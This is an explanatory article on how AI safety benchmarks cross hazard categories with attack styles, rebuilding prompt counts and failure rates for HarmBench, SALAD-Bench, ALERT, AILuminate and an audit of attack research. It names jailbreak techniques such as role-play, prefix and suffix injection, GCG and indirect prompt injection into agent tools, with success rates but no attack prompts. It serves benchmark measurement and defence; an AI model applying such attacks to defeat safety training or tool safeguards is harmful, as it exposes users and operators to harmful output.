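# Counting Filled Cells in Hazard-by-Attack Grids of AI Safety Benchmarks

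## What a grid of hazards and attack styles records

A safety benchmark is a collection of prompts for testing whether a language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, will produce harmful answers when asked for them. Developers train these models to refuse harmful requests, such as those for help with fraud or encouragement to self-harm, and a benchmark estimates how often the refusals fail. Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, describe how developers cite benchmark results in the documents that accompany new models, auditors use them when advising on deployment, and regulatory frameworks such as the EU AI Act increasingly draw on them for risk assessment.

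An evaluator sends each prompt to the model and records the response, which a judge then labels safe or unsafe. The judge can be a person but is more often another language model, because there can be thousands of prompts. The failure rate is the number of unsafe responses divided by the total number of responses. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from the nonprofit MLCommons, uses this percentage as a model's score and then converts it into a grade from Poor to Excellent. When the prompts are deliberate attempts to get around a model's refusals, researchers usually call the same rate the attack success rate.

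Benchmark prompts commonly carry two labels. The hazard category is the type of harm that a prompt aims to elicit, such as a privacy violation or self-harm. The attack style is the form of the request, such as a plain question, a role-play or a text with altered spelling. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, call the two dimensions "complementary and orthogonal", since the same attack style can be used for any hazard. They tested eight models on 264 seed prompts (original requests from which a tester makes variants), first unchanged and then rewritten as attacks. The failure rate rose from 1.56% to 16.67% for violent crimes but fell from 20.31% to 17.67% for sexual content. A correction for attack style that fitted one of these hazards would be wrong for the other, which is a good reason to examine hazard and style together.

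The grid is a table with hazard categories as rows and attack styles as columns. Each cell holds every prompt that carries both labels. It has a prompt count and, once a model has answered the prompts, a failure rate. A one-way table gives results by hazard or attack style alone and pools the results across the other axis.

### An invented grid of nine cells

The figures below are made up. Each entry gives the number of failures, then the number of prompts, then the failure rate.

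| | Plain question | Role-play | Altered text | All styles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy violation | 3 of 300 (1%) | no prompts | 3 of 100 (3%) | 6 of 400 (1.5%) |
| Self-harm | 3 of 280 (1.1%) | 12 of 20 (60%) | no prompts | 15 of 300 (5%) |
| Fraud | 1 of 120 (0.8%) | 2 of 180 (1.1%) | no prompts | 3 of 300 (1%) |
| All hazards | 7 of 700 (1%) | 14 of 200 (7%) | 3 of 100 (3%) | 24 of 1,000 (2.4%) |

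Every hazard here has at least 300 prompts and every attack style at least 100, so it would be true to say that the benchmark covers three hazards and three attack styles. Yet three of the nine combinations have no prompts, so their failure rates are undefined rather than zero. The altered-text column is the most misleading part of the table. A reader who saw only its total would learn that the model fails on 3% of altered-text prompts, but not that all 100 of those prompts concern privacy.

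The model gave unsafe answers to 12 of the 20 role-play prompts about self-harm, but its overall failure rate was only 2.4%. That cell contains 2% of the prompts and accounts for half of all the failures. The overall rate is an average of the cell rates, weighted by the number of prompts in each cell, so a small cell has little effect on it. Depending on how many of those 20 prompts the model failed, the overall rate could have ranged only from 1.2% to 3.2%.

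The one-way tables give a hint, because self-harm is the worst row and role-play the worst column. But both figures are far below 60%, and the failure rate for self-harm role-play prompts cannot be calculated from them. Suppose a second benchmark has 280, 80 and 40 privacy prompts in the three styles, and 210, 60 and 30 prompts for each of the other two hazards. It has the same row and column totals as the first, but no empty cells. Its failures could also match every row and column figure, with only 9 failures in its 60 self-harm role-play prompts, or 15%, compared with 60% in the first grid.

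*AgentHazard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tests agents, meaning language models that operate a computer, on ten kinds of harmful outcome crossed with ten attack strategies. It lists the number of test cases in each of the hundred cells. The total is 2,653, or about 27 per cell, and the spread is deliberately uneven because some combinations produced realistic cases that ran reliably, while others were brittle or gave the harmful purpose away. The paper reports failure rates by outcome and by strategy separately, so a reader cannot see which combinations defeat the agents. Empty cells are not always due to carelessness. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (2026), an audit of attack research, has a 24-cell matrix with five empty cells, three of which represent attacks that are logically possible but missing from the literature it collected.

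### Why benchmark authors divide their prompts

A single percentage is easy to read, but *ALERT* (Tedeschi, Friedrich and colleagues, 2024) sorts more than 45,000 prompts into 32 narrow hazard categories and gives four reasons for a taxonomy this fine.

A written list of hazards helps designers check coverage, because they can write prompts for each hazard and notice which have none. A hazard that nobody thought of has no row, so the grid doesn't show that it is missing.

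The best-supported reason to label every prompt and response by hazard is that the labels let a developer see where a model is weak and how its weaknesses compare with another model's. The version of GPT-4 that Tedeschi and colleagues tested in 2024 gave safe responses 99.18% of the time overall, but only 82.07% of the time on prompts about cannabis. Its rate was at least 97% in each of the other 31 categories. Li, Dong and colleagues (2024) make the same case for the 66 categories in *SALAD-Bench*, arguing that a high overall safety rate should not obscure the areas where a model is risky.

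Several countries allow cannabis use while others forbid it, so a company may also reasonably decide that some of those "unsafe" answers are acceptable where it operates. With separate categories, it can drop the cannabis prompts and recompute the score. Ghosh and colleagues similarly publish a grade for each hazard because different products face different hazards, and they let assessors leave out sexual content where the application makes it harmless.

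*ALERT* gives as its last reason that earlier taxonomies were too general for detailed evaluation. This seems mostly to restate the argument about diagnosis as a criticism of rival benchmarks.

All four reasons concern the rows, but the argument from diagnosis applies equally to columns and cells. Tedeschi and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 gave harmful answers to 14.10% of the prompts in their role-play-based attack style, against 0.24% for the style in which a hostile instruction follows an innocent one. They report these rates only by attack style. To find out whether the harmful answers to role-play prompts were spread evenly over the 32 hazards or came largely from a few, such as cannabis, a reader has to go back to the released prompts and responses, although the taxonomy was meant to answer this kind of question.

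### Three claims and the evidence for each

Someone who publishes a grid with a number in every cell can use it to support the claim that the benchmark contains prompts for each combination of hazard and attack style, that the tester knows the model's failure rate on those prompts, or that the model is safe against them. These claims differ greatly in strength.

To show that the prompts exist, the tester needs the data set, with each prompt correctly labeled by hazard and attack style. Anyone with access can then count the prompts without running a model. The claim that they exist is modest, but it can still be false. The pool of test requests in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) combines three published prompt sets, HarmBench, AdvBench and StrongREJECT, none of which had prompts about privacy or about suicide and self-harm. The final pool of 875 includes 30 prompts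 that the researchers wrote by hand to fill the gap.

Measuring the failure rate also requires responses from the model, a definition of failure, a judge who applies it properly, and enough different prompts. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) points out that a published percentage can be the share of individual answers that were harmful, or the share of requests that drew at least one harmful answer in several attempts. If a model gives one harmful answer in five attempts on each of 20 requests, its failure rate is 20% by the first definition and 100% by the second.

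The choice of judge can matter even more. Khan and Hadfield-Menell collected responses from 13 models and scored them with the judging procedures of several benchmarks. On the ForbiddenQuestions prompts, that benchmark's own procedure, which treats nearly any answer as a failure, gave an unsafe rate of 97%, while the JailbreakBench procedure, which requires specific harmful detail to count a response as unsafe, gave about 12%. A failure rate depends on the model, the prompts and the judging procedure, so the tester has to name all three.

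The number of prompts also matters. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), a study of safety training across languages, has only one to five requests in many of its hazard subcategories, so the failure rates for those subcategories rest on very little evidence. Maple and colleagues had 24 seed prompts per hazard. Their reported rate of 1.56% for plain requests about violent crime represents three unsafe responses out of 192, pooled across eight models. For a single model, one more unsafe response would shift the rate by about four percentage points. They withhold the hazard-level results of individual models until they can attach margins of error, which seems the right decision. In the invented grid, 12 failures in 20 prompts are enough to show that something is wrong, but not to estimate the rate precisely, since the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 39% to 78%. If the 20 prompts were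 rewordings of two original requests, even that range would be too narrow.

A claim that the model is safe against a kind of request is mostly about prompts that nobody has tested. Supporting it requires some reason to think that the tested prompts represent the rest and that the failure rate is low enough for the intended use. Showing that the model is unsafe takes much less evidence. Twelve failures in 20 prompts show that it is not safe against role-play requests about self-harm, but 20 refusals would not have settled whether it is safe.

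Researchers discuss the link between tested and untested prompts as a question of validity. A test has content validity if its tasks cover the relevant domain. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, observes that a benchmark can return the same score every time even if it covers too little of the domain. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found recurring weaknesses in the tasks and scoring that undermine the conclusions. According to *EvalSafetyGap*, 27% of the benchmarks drew at least some of their items by convenience sampling, which means using items that were easily available.

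A row's label is weak evidence of what the row covers. Khan and Hadfield-Menell checked whether different benchmarks rank the 13 models in the same order when they test nominally the same hazard. The average rank correlation, where 1 would mean identical orderings, was 0.84 for fraud and deception but 0.29 for privacy. A model that does well in one benchmark's privacy row may therefore do badly in another's, and neither result alone would justify calling the model safe on privacy.

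A fixed list of prompts also cannot adapt to a model as an attacker can. Ghosh and colleagues expect that an expert who tailored attacks to one model would find a substantially higher failure rate than their benchmark does, and they write that "no evaluation system can guarantee safety". In preliminary work they describe, the company PRISM Eval adjusted its prompts in response to a model's behaviour and raised the prompts' success rate from 8% to 78% in fewer than five rounds.

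## Reconstructing the grid of a published benchmark

HarmBench, SALAD-Bench, ALERT and AILuminate all sort their prompts by hazard and present at least some requests in more than one form. None of their main results tables shows hazard and attack style together. To count the prompts for a particular combination, a reader has to rebuild the grid from the released prompts or, if the prompts are secret, from the published account of how the grid was filled.

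### The procedure

Reconstructing the grid starts with the labels on each prompt. The hazard usually has its own field in the data file, while the attack style may be a field, part of the file name, or a property shared by every prompt in a separate file. Some taxonomies have several levels, and the number of rows depends on which level the reader picks. SALAD-Bench has 6 domains, divided into 16 tasks and then 66 categories, so the same prompts can make a table with 6, 16 or 66 rows, with fewer prompts per cell in the longer tables.

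The next step is to find out which labels the benchmark crosses. Two axes cross only if individual prompts carry a label from each. A paper can list 32 hazards and four attack styles without having a single cell, if the hazard labels are on one set of prompts and the style labels are on another. When prompts carry both labels, it also matters how the cells were filled. MLCommons commissioned a fixed number of prompts for each combination in AILuminate. HarmBench uses programs to apply each attack to every request. SALAD-Bench kept whichever attack prompts worked best, so the number in each cell depends on that selection.

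A spreadsheet's pivot table can do the count quickly, but it lists only the combinations that occur. To see the empty cells, a reader has to enter the full list of hazards and styles from the paper first. The row and column sums should match the totals in the paper. In three of the four benchmarks below they don't quite match. Such a mismatch is worth investigating because the released file may be a later version or may not meet a stated minimum.

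The last step is to compare the count with the published results. For each table, a reader needs to know which prompts it covers and which labels were pooled to make it. Two one-way tables made from the same prompts limit the values that the grid's cells can take, as in the invented nine-cell grid. But if the hazard table covers plain requests and the style table covers attacks, the tables are margins of two different grids and there is no such limit.

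### HarmBench

Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) assembled 510 harmful "behaviours" for *HarmBench*. Each is a short description of something a model should not do, and it can serve as a prompt without changes. The researchers summarised the usage policies of four AI companies, wrote the behaviours by hand using the summary as a guide, and gave each behaviour two labels.

The semantic category is the hazard, which is one of seven: cybercrime, chemical and biological weapons and drugs, copyright violations, misinformation, harassment and bullying, illegal activities, and general harm. The functional type mostly describes the form of the request. The 200 standard behaviours are self-contained requests, the 100 contextual ones refer to an accompanying passage of text, and the 110 multimodal ones come with an image. The remaining 100 ask for copyrighted text.

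*A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) presents these as the benchmark's two axes, but the functional types are only partly attack styles. Copyright is a type of harm, and it appears on both axes. The contextual behaviours also differ from the standard ones in content as well as form, because HarmBench's researchers added them to get requests that a search engine can't satisfy. In a small test, one of the researchers searched Google for 20 behaviours from each of several sets and found half of those from AdvBench, an older collection, but none of HarmBench's contextual ones. A higher failure rate on contextual behaviours could therefore come from the extra text or from the more specific requests.

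Four types and seven categories make 28 cells, with an average of about 18 behaviours per cell. That average is misleading because the 100 copyright behaviours all belong in the copyright category, so the other six cells of their type are empty by definition. If the other three types contain no copyright requests, only 19 cells can contain behaviours. One contains the 100 copyright behaviours, and the other 18 share 410, or about 23 each.

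The body of the paper gives the four type totals but not the 28 cell counts. A reader can get these counts by tabulating the released list, where every behaviour has both a type and a category label. Mazeika and colleagues must have made such a table at some point, because they sampled from the intersections of type and category to choose 100 behaviours for developing attacks and defences, leaving 410 for testing. They then adjusted the selection by hand. They used an earlier version of the categories, so the split is only roughly proportional across the present ones.

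The category labels are also broad. An appendix places privacy violations under general harm, encouragement of self-harm under harassment and bullying, and help with suicide under illegal activities. Someone reading only the seven names would find no row for privacy or self-harm. This may be why *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* found no HarmBench prompts on either subject, although the appendix lists both.

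#### The attack axis

The attacks form a third axis, and nobody wrote prompts to fill it. Mazeika and colleagues treat the rewording of a request as part of an attack rather than part of the data set, so each behaviour appears in the list once. An attack method takes a behaviour and generates one or more test cases from it. The target model answers them, and a classifier decides whether each answer shows the behaviour. For a behaviour y, an attack g and a model f, the attack success rate is

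ASR(y, g, f) = (test cases whose answer shows y) ÷ (all test cases that g generated for y)

The rate for a cell is the average of this value over the cell's behaviours. The attack and the model are both inputs to the formula, and many attacks tailor their text to the target model. A cell on this axis is therefore one category of behaviours, run through one attack against one model, and its test cases do not exist until someone runs the computation. One of the stronger attacks, GCG, took 20 minutes on a high-end graphics processor to produce one test case for a small model. At that speed, a column for one such model, with 400 text behaviours, would take about 133 hours on one processor.

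The paper includes 18 attack methods, 15 for text and three for images. It also includes a baseline that sends the behaviour unchanged, which corresponds to the plain-question column of other grids. The text attacks and the baseline make 16 columns, which across seven hazards gives 112 cells for each model. Every method is run on all 400 text behaviours, so no hazard is missing from any attack.

In HarmBench, an entire attack column can be empty for a particular model. The eight closed models in the text results, such as GPT-4 and Claude 2, have figures in only eight of the 16 columns, and several of the missing attacks need access to a model's internal parameters. The number of filled cells therefore depends on the model being tested, unlike in a benchmark with a fixed list of prompts.

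A computed column also has settings that a written prompt lacks. Some of the original attacks used closed models to write or score their attempts. Mazeika and colleagues replaced these with an open model, Mixtral 8x7B, to save money, and they accept that this can weaken the attacks. They also found that the length of the generated answers could change the success rate by up to 30% under an older scoring method, so they fixed it at 512 tokens, or word fragments. Two studies that label a column with the same attack name may therefore have used different models or settings.

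#### The published results

For text, the paper reports success rates by attack and model for all behaviours together, and separately for standard, contextual and copyright behaviours. The separate tables cover every combination of type and attack where the attack was feasible, and are more useful than the pooled table. R2D2, a model the researchers trained to resist GCG, complied with 14.2% of unaltered requests overall, but with 1% for standard behaviours, 7% for copyright and 48% for contextual ones. The training made the model very good at refusing short, self-contained requests, but left it vulnerable to the same kind of request with a document attached.

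Results by hazard are available only as averages over all the attacks. Across the open models, the average is similar for every hazard except copyright, where an attack succeeds only if the model reproduces the protected text. For other hazards, a clear attempt by the model is enough. Individual models vary more across hazards. Llama 2 and the GPT models failed most often on misinformation, while Baichuan 2 and Starling failed most often on chemical and biological weapons and drugs. To fix either weakness, a developer would need to know which attacks caused it, which requires checking the individual outputs or running the attacks again.

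A few published figures are worth recomputing along the way. The averages at the bottom of the copyright table seem wrong, because the GCG average is 50.7% but no model in that column exceeds 10%.

### SALAD-Bench

Li and colleagues made four sets of prompts, and each needs its own count. The base set has 21,318 plain questions. A version of GPT-3.5 that they had trained on harmful examples generated 15,433 of these, and the rest come from eight existing data sets. The other three sets, all derived from the base set, contain 5,000 attack-enhanced questions, 200 defence-enhanced questions and about 4,000 multiple-choice questions.

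The paper states that every category has at least 200 base questions, but its appendix lists ten with fewer. Trade affairs has 86, labor issues 114 and government secrets 140, while theft has 964. The appendix also refers to 65 categories, although the main text has 66. With 65, the average is 328 questions per category. The stated minimum is wrong for nearly one category in six, but these discrepancies do little harm to the base set, where even the smallest categories have dozens of questions.

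The attack-enhanced set is much smaller, but how the researchers selected it matters more than its size. They put the base questions to a range of models and kept about 4,000 that the models rarely refused. They then applied five kinds of attack to these questions: human-written templates, precomputed suffixes, and three automated methods called TAP, GPTFuzzer and AutoDAN. This produced roughly 240,000 candidates. They tested all of them on the models and kept the 5,000 (about 2%) that drew unsafe answers from the largest share of models.

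This selection sets no minimum number of prompts for any category or attack. If one kind of template worked on nearly everything, most of the 5,000 prompts could use it, and very few might cover a hazard that models reliably refuse. An even spread would give 77 prompts per category, or 15 per combination of category and attack. The actual counts could be very uneven, which only a tabulation of the data can show.

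Li and colleagues report safety rates for 24 models on both the base set and the attack-enhanced set. They break these results down by domain, task and each of the 65 categories, but not by attack. Their table of attack methods uses different prompts (50 requests from AdvBench and the 200 questions behind the defence-enhanced set) and a single target model, Llama-2-7B-Chat.

The results by hazard rest on 5,000 prompts that the researchers picked because attacks succeeded. The results by attack rest largely on 200 questions they picked because attacks tended to fail, so the two sets of results can't be combined into a grid. The 200 questions are also too few for a grid of their own, with about three per category. The table of attacks needs care too, because it has two figures for the human-written templates on the plain versions of those questions. At least one of the 20 templates worked on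 95% of the questions, but the average template worked on only 14.3%.

The selection also affects comparisons between the base and attack-enhanced sets. Gemini's safety rate fell from 88.32% on the base set to 19.98% on the attack-enhanced set, and Claude 2's fell from 99.77% to 88.02%. Li and colleagues observe that the hardest domains also change, from malicious use and socioeconomic harms in the base set to information and safety harms, along with harms to autonomy and integrity, in the attack-enhanced set. The attacks might explain this change, but the filter might equally explain it, since the questions in a given row differ between the two sets. Separating these explanations would require comparing each attack prompt with the plain question it came from.

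The researchers filled only the multiple-choice set by quota. They drew the same number of base questions from each category and turned each question into two items, one asking for the safe options and one for the unsafe options. With about 4,000 items over 65 categories, each category has roughly 30 base questions. These items test whether a model can recognize a safe answer, which is a different skill from refusing a harmful request, so they don't belong in the same grid as the rest.

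### ALERT

ALERT (Tedeschi et al.) has 32 hazard categories in six groups, about 15,000 standard prompts and about 30,000 adversarial ones. Each adversarial prompt uses one of four strategies: suffix injection, prefix injection, token manipulation or jailbreaking. Every prompt in both sets has one of the 32 category labels, so the adversarial prompts can be sorted by hazard and strategy into a grid of 128 cells. The strategy columns overlap somewhat, because the jailbreaking strategy combines role-play with some of the others.

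The stated sizes are approximate and don't quite add up. Tedeschi and colleagues give about 7,000 prompts for each of the four strategies, which would make 28,000. They report exactly 7,042 for jailbreaking, so if the total is 30,000, the other three must average more than 7,600. *Alignment with Preference Optimization Is All You Need for LLM Safety* (2024), which used ALERT to test its own models, puts the two sets at 14,000 and 31,000. The average cell holds about 220 prompts if the total is 28,000 and 234 if it is 30,000.

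#### Recovering the row sizes from percentages

An appendix to the paper has statistics on the data set, but readers can also work out the size of many rows from the results. This method is useful when a paper reports percentages without counts. If a category has n prompts, every model's safety rate in that category must be a whole number divided by n. Ten models give ten fractions, and often only one plausible n fits them all.

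For cannabis, the published safety rates include 82.07% for GPT-4, 99.60% for Llama 2 and 24.30% for Alpaca. These match 206, 250 and 61 safe answers out of 251 prompts, and the other seven rates also fit 251. GPT-4's poor result on cannabis represents 45 unsafe answers. The same method gives 201 prompts for kidnapping, 106 for tobacco and 101 for hatred of poor people, which is just above the researchers' minimum of 100. Injury crimes must have more than 1,500 prompts, because Llama 2's rate of 99.94% is impossible with fewer.

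The calculation also settles which prompts the category table covers. The formal definition of the safety score in the paper includes both standard and adversarial prompts. If the table did too, 101 prompts about poor people would have to include the attacks, and the standard set would fall below its own minimum. The table must cover the standard set alone. (Applied to HarmBench's results on its test behaviours, the method gives 159 standard behaviours where the stated split implies 160, a difference too small to matter.)

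The rows are so uneven that the average of 220 prompts per adversarial cell is a poor guide to any particular cell. If the adversarial prompts follow the same proportions as the standard ones, hatred of poor people would have about 50 prompts under each strategy, and injury crimes more than 700. That assumption still needs to be checked in the data.

#### The missing table

One of the paper's two main results tables gives the safety rate by category for the standard prompts, and the other gives the success rate by strategy for the adversarial prompts. The paper doesn't include a table of the 32 categories by the four strategies, and these two tables can't replace it because they have no prompts in common.

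For Mistral, one of the ten models, the separate rates by attack and by hazard don't show which hazards each attack affected. Mistral answered 49.29% of the prefix-injection prompts harmfully but only 6.01% of the jailbreaking prompts, although jailbreaking was the most effective strategy against most of the models. On standard prompts, it was safe 100% of the time on extreme thinness and 26.86% of the time on kidnapping. Prefix injection may have overcome Mistral's refusals on extreme thinness, or it may have added little to the harmful answers Mistral already gave to plain requests about kidnapping and theft. The first would be a far more serious finding about the attack, but the 49.29% rate is compatible with both.

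Unlike the gaps in HarmBench, this one takes little work to fill. A reader who has the safety labels for the released answers, or who reruns a judge on them, can group the adversarial results by category and strategy without generating new answers.

### AILuminate

AILuminate v1.0 has the most regular grid of the four. Ghosh and colleagues describe 12 hazards and two "personas", or kinds of user. The naive persona asks for harmful content directly. The knowledgeable persona understands the basics of safety measures and might, for example, give a misleading reason for the request. The personas are a coarse substitute for attack styles: one column covers plain questions and the other covers simple attempts at persuasion. Neither represents an expert who keeps adjusting an attack in response to the model's answers.

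The benchmark has two sets of 12,000 prompts, an official one for grading and a practice one for developers, both drawn at random from the same pool. Each set has 1,000 prompts per hazard. MLCommons required its suppliers to spread their prompts evenly over hazards and personas, so each of the 24 cells in a set should hold about 500 prompts.

An outsider can't confirm this for the official set, which MLCommons keeps confidential so that developers don't train their models on it. The full practice set is available on request, and 10% of it, or 1,200 prompts, is public. That is about 50 prompts per cell if the public part has the same proportions. A grid rebuilt from the public file uses a sample a tenth the size of the one used for grading.

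MLCommons publishes grades overall and for each hazard, but not for each persona. A product that did well against naive users and badly against knowledgeable ones could therefore get the same grade as one that was mediocre against both. The data needed to tell them apart exist, because suppliers had to label every prompt with its persona. MLCommons also encouraged, but did not require, suppliers to record each prompt's rhetorical or tactical style, which would have allowed finer columns.

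Two features of the rows affect what a count means. Specialized advice is a single hazard, but its 1,000 prompts have to cover four subjects: elections, finance, health and law. Also, the judge marks a response as unsafe if it violates the rules for any hazard, not just the one on the prompt's label. A failure in the privacy row is therefore a harmful answer to a prompt about privacy, but the harm may be of another type.

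#### Later languages and the Jailbreak benchmark

Version 1.0 was in English only, with French, Hindi and Simplified Chinese planned. MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* lists safety tests in English, French and Chinese, and jailbreak tests in English. It reports 59,624 prompts and 477 images across the whole family, and 109 models tested. Dividing the 59,624 prompts by 12 hazards would not give a row size, because the total combines different languages and kinds of test, each with its own grid.

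The Jailbreak benchmark adds the attack axis that the personas only imply. In draft v0.5, MLCommons kept the safety benchmark's hazard taxonomy and grading method and added attacks. One version covers text and another covers text with images. A tester measures a model's ordinary safety grade, then applies public jailbreak attacks and measures how far the result falls. MLCommons calls this difference the Resilience Gap and reports it overall and for each hazard.

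In the grid, every hazard has two columns, plain and attacked, with all the attacks pooled in the second. A developer can see how much worse a model does on a hazard such as defamation when someone attacks it, but not which attack was responsible. For the draft, MLCommons tested 39 models and found that none did as well under attack as its safety rating. It withheld the models' names, so outsiders can't match these gaps to products.

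Version 1.0 of the Jailbreak benchmark (Maple and colleagues, 2026) makes the crossing of hazards and attacks clearer because both columns start from the same seed prompts. It has 264 seeds, 24 per hazard, which gives 11 hazards rather than 12. Each seed keeps its hazard label when it becomes an attack. This resembles HarmBench more than AILuminate v1.0, which uses different prompts for the two personas. The design has a clear advantage over SALAD-Bench's because a difference between the columns can't come from a difference in the questions. But each row contains only 24 separate requests, no matter how many attacked versions someone makes of them.

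### The four benchmarks side by side

The table below uses the most detailed hazard level in each benchmark. The average is the number of prompts divided by the number of cells. Only the AILuminate designs come close to an even spread of prompts across cells.

The total number of prompts is a poor guide to the size of the cells. SALAD-Bench is larger than either AILuminate set, but its attack-enhanced part has about 15 prompts per cell, compared with AILuminate's 500. HarmBench has the shortest list of requests apart from the Jailbreak seeds, but each text request appears in every attack column that a tester can run. Of the four, only HarmBench has main tables that break results down by attack and a second label at once, and the second label is the type of request rather than the hazard.

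| Benchmark or set | Axes | Cells | Prompts | Average per cell | Results published by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench, as written | 7 hazards × 4 types | 28 | 510 | 18 | Type; hazard |
| HarmBench text, as run | 7 hazards × 16 attack columns, including the unaltered request | 112 per model | 400, reused in each column | 57 | Attack and type together; hazard with attacks pooled |
| SALAD-Bench base | 65 hazards | 65 | 21,318 | 328 | Hazard |
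| SALAD-Bench attack-enhanced | 65 hazards × 5 kinds of attack | 325 | 5,000 | 15 | Hazard with attacks pooled |
| ALERT standard | 32 hazards | 32 | About 15,000 | About 470 | Hazard |
| ALERT adversarial | 32 hazards × 4 strategies | 128 | About 30,000 | 220 to 234 | Strategy with hazards pooled |
| AILuminate v1.0, each set | 12 hazards × 2 personas | 24 | 12,000 | 500 | Hazard with personas pooled |
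| AILuminate Jailbreak v1.0 | 11 hazards × plain or attacked | 22 | 264 seeds, reused in both columns | 24 seeds | Hazard, plain and attacked, with models pooled |

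## Deciding which cells count as filled

Anyone who publishes a coverage figure has to decide what a cell must contain to count as filled, which cells belong in the denominator, and whether all cells count equally. The general formula is

coverage = (total weight of the filled cells) ÷ (total weight of all cells that should be filled)

With equal weights, this is the number of filled cells divided by the number that should be filled. Each of these decisions can change the result by tens of percentage points, even though none requires a new prompt or another model answer.

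### One invented grid under several rules

The grid below contains 1,687 made-up prompts.

| | Plain question | Role-play | Fictional story | Altered text | False authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy violation | 400 | 120 | 0 | 60 | 5 |
| Self-harm | 300 | 30 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Fraud | 250 | 150 | 40 | 110 | 2 |
| Erotic fiction | 200 | 0 | 0 | 12 | 0 |

Its coverage can be anything from 35% to 100%.

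| Rule | Calculation | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 prompt | 14 of 20 cells | 70% |
| At least 10 prompts | 11 of 20 cells | 55% |
| At least 100 prompts | 7 of 20 cells | 35% |
| At least 1 prompt, leaving out erotic fiction as a fictional story | 14 of 19 cells | 74% |
| At least 100 prompts, leaving out false authority | 7 of 16 cells | 44% |
| At least 1 prompt, leaving out all empty cells | 14 of 14 cells | 100% |
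| At least 100 prompts, cells weighted by their prompts | 1,530 of 1,687 prompts | 91% |
| At least 100 prompts, cells weighted by assumed use | see below | 76% |

Raising the minimum from one prompt per cell to 100 halves the coverage. Leaving one cell out of the denominator has a much smaller effect, and is reasonable here because a request for erotic fiction already asks for a story, so the fictional-story version isn't a different style. Leaving out every empty cell gives any benchmark 100% coverage, because only filled cells remain in the denominator.

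Weighting cells by their number of prompts is almost as circular. A large cell is more likely to reach the minimum, and it also counts for more once it does. Weights from outside the benchmark avoid this problem. For the last row of the table, suppose 70% of harmful requests are plain questions, the other four styles share the rest equally, and each style is spread evenly over the hazards. The four plain-question cells contribute 70 points, and the other three cells with at least 100 prompts contribute 5.6. Those weights might suit the developer of a consumer chatbot, but not someone worried about determined attackers, who would have little reason to stick to plain questions.

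### The audit of HarmBench, InjecAgent and AgentDojo

The most detailed published example is *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, an audit by Karthik Iyer and three colleagues at the security company Palo Alto Networks. They used a language model to extract 6,366 mentions of attacks from 932 papers. After merging different names for the same attack, they had 2,521 attacks, which they sorted into a taxonomy of 507 types. The papers contained examples of 401 types. The researchers added the other 106 from the wider security literature and their own reasoning about possible threats.

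They then placed every type in a grid of four targets and six techniques. The target, which sets the row, is what the attacker wants: harmful output, control of the model's tools, private information, or disruption of the service. The technique is defined by the defence that the attack gets around. Persuasion, for example, gets around safety training, and obfuscation gets around input filters. The rows are much broader than hazard categories, and all seven of HarmBench's hazards fall in the harmful output row.

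The table gives the number of attack types in each cell and the benchmarks that cover that cell. H is HarmBench, I is InjecAgent and A is AgentDojo. InjecAgent and AgentDojo test whether an agent obeys hostile instructions planted in its tools' output.

| | Instructional | Persuasion | Obfuscation | Cross-modal | Indirect injection | Model internals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful output | 78 (H, partial) | 108 (H) | 125 (H) | 53 (H, partial) | 0 | 13 |
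| Control of tools | 9 | 4 | 2 | 8 | 45 (I, A) | 0 |
| Private information | 10 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 0 (I, A) | 13 |
| Service disruption | 13 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 7 |

The three benchmarks cover at most 6 of the 24 cells, or 25%. Excluding the two partly covered cells leaves 4, or 17%. Iyer and colleagues also checked AdvBench, JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT, which added no cells. None of the six benchmarks tests service disruption or attacks on model internals. HarmBench shares no cells with InjecAgent or AgentDojo, but those two cover the same pair of cells, contrary to the paper's claim that the three main benchmarks have no cells in common.

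#### What fills a cell

In this audit, a benchmark fully covers a cell if it has at least five attack methods there or a test suite dedicated to that cell. One to four methods count as partial coverage if the cell is not the benchmark's focus. The number of prompts does not matter, so InjecAgent's 510 tests for control of tools and 544 for private information count only as filling their cells.

Two of HarmBench's cells are borderline. It has exactly five persuasion methods, but two are variants of the same attack, TAP. Counting these as one method would leave persuasion only partly covered and reduce the number of fully covered cells from four to three. The cross-modal cell has only two methods, but HarmBench includes 110 behaviours written for use with images, which could reasonably count as a dedicated suite. Counting them as one would raise the number from four to five. Strict coverage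 is between 12.5% and 21%, depending on these judgements.

#### Which cells belong in the denominator

Iyer and colleagues keep the five cells with no attack types in the denominator, including two where an attacker would have to defeat two defences at once. They consider it unlikely but not impossible that a single technique could do this. Removing those two cells would raise coverage only to 6 of 22, or 27%.

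Removing all five gives 5 of 19, or 26%, because two of the benchmarks cover one of the supposedly empty cells. The taxonomy has no attack type for stealing private information through indirect injection, although InjecAgent alone has 544 tests of it. This gap seems to come from how the researchers collected or sorted the attacks, since research on this kind of attack exists.

Narrowing the grid changes the result more. Service disruption has to be measured in cost and delay, and many attacks on model internals need access that ordinary users don't have. A benchmark that sends prompts and judges the text of the answers can't test either properly. Without that row and column, the benchmarks cover 6 of 15 cells, or 40%. The full grid is a sensible denominator for asking what public benchmarks collectively leave out, but a poor basis for criticising HarmBench, which is meant to test harmful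 output.

#### Whether cells count equally

Weighting each cell by its number of attack types raises coverage from 25% to about 80%, because the six covered cells contain 409 of the 507 types. Excluding partial coverage lowers the count to 278 types, or 55%, so the fill rule matters more with these weights than with equal ones.

Iyer and colleagues prefer equal weights because the number of attack types in a cell reflects how much researchers have studied it, which may have little to do with the danger. Only 27 types disrupt a service, but one published attack made reasoning models generate up to 46 times as many tokens while still answering correctly. Another cut a service's throughput to 1% of capacity with five requests a minute. A benchmark of harmful text doesn't test whether a company's service can withstand such attacks, however many attack types it covers.

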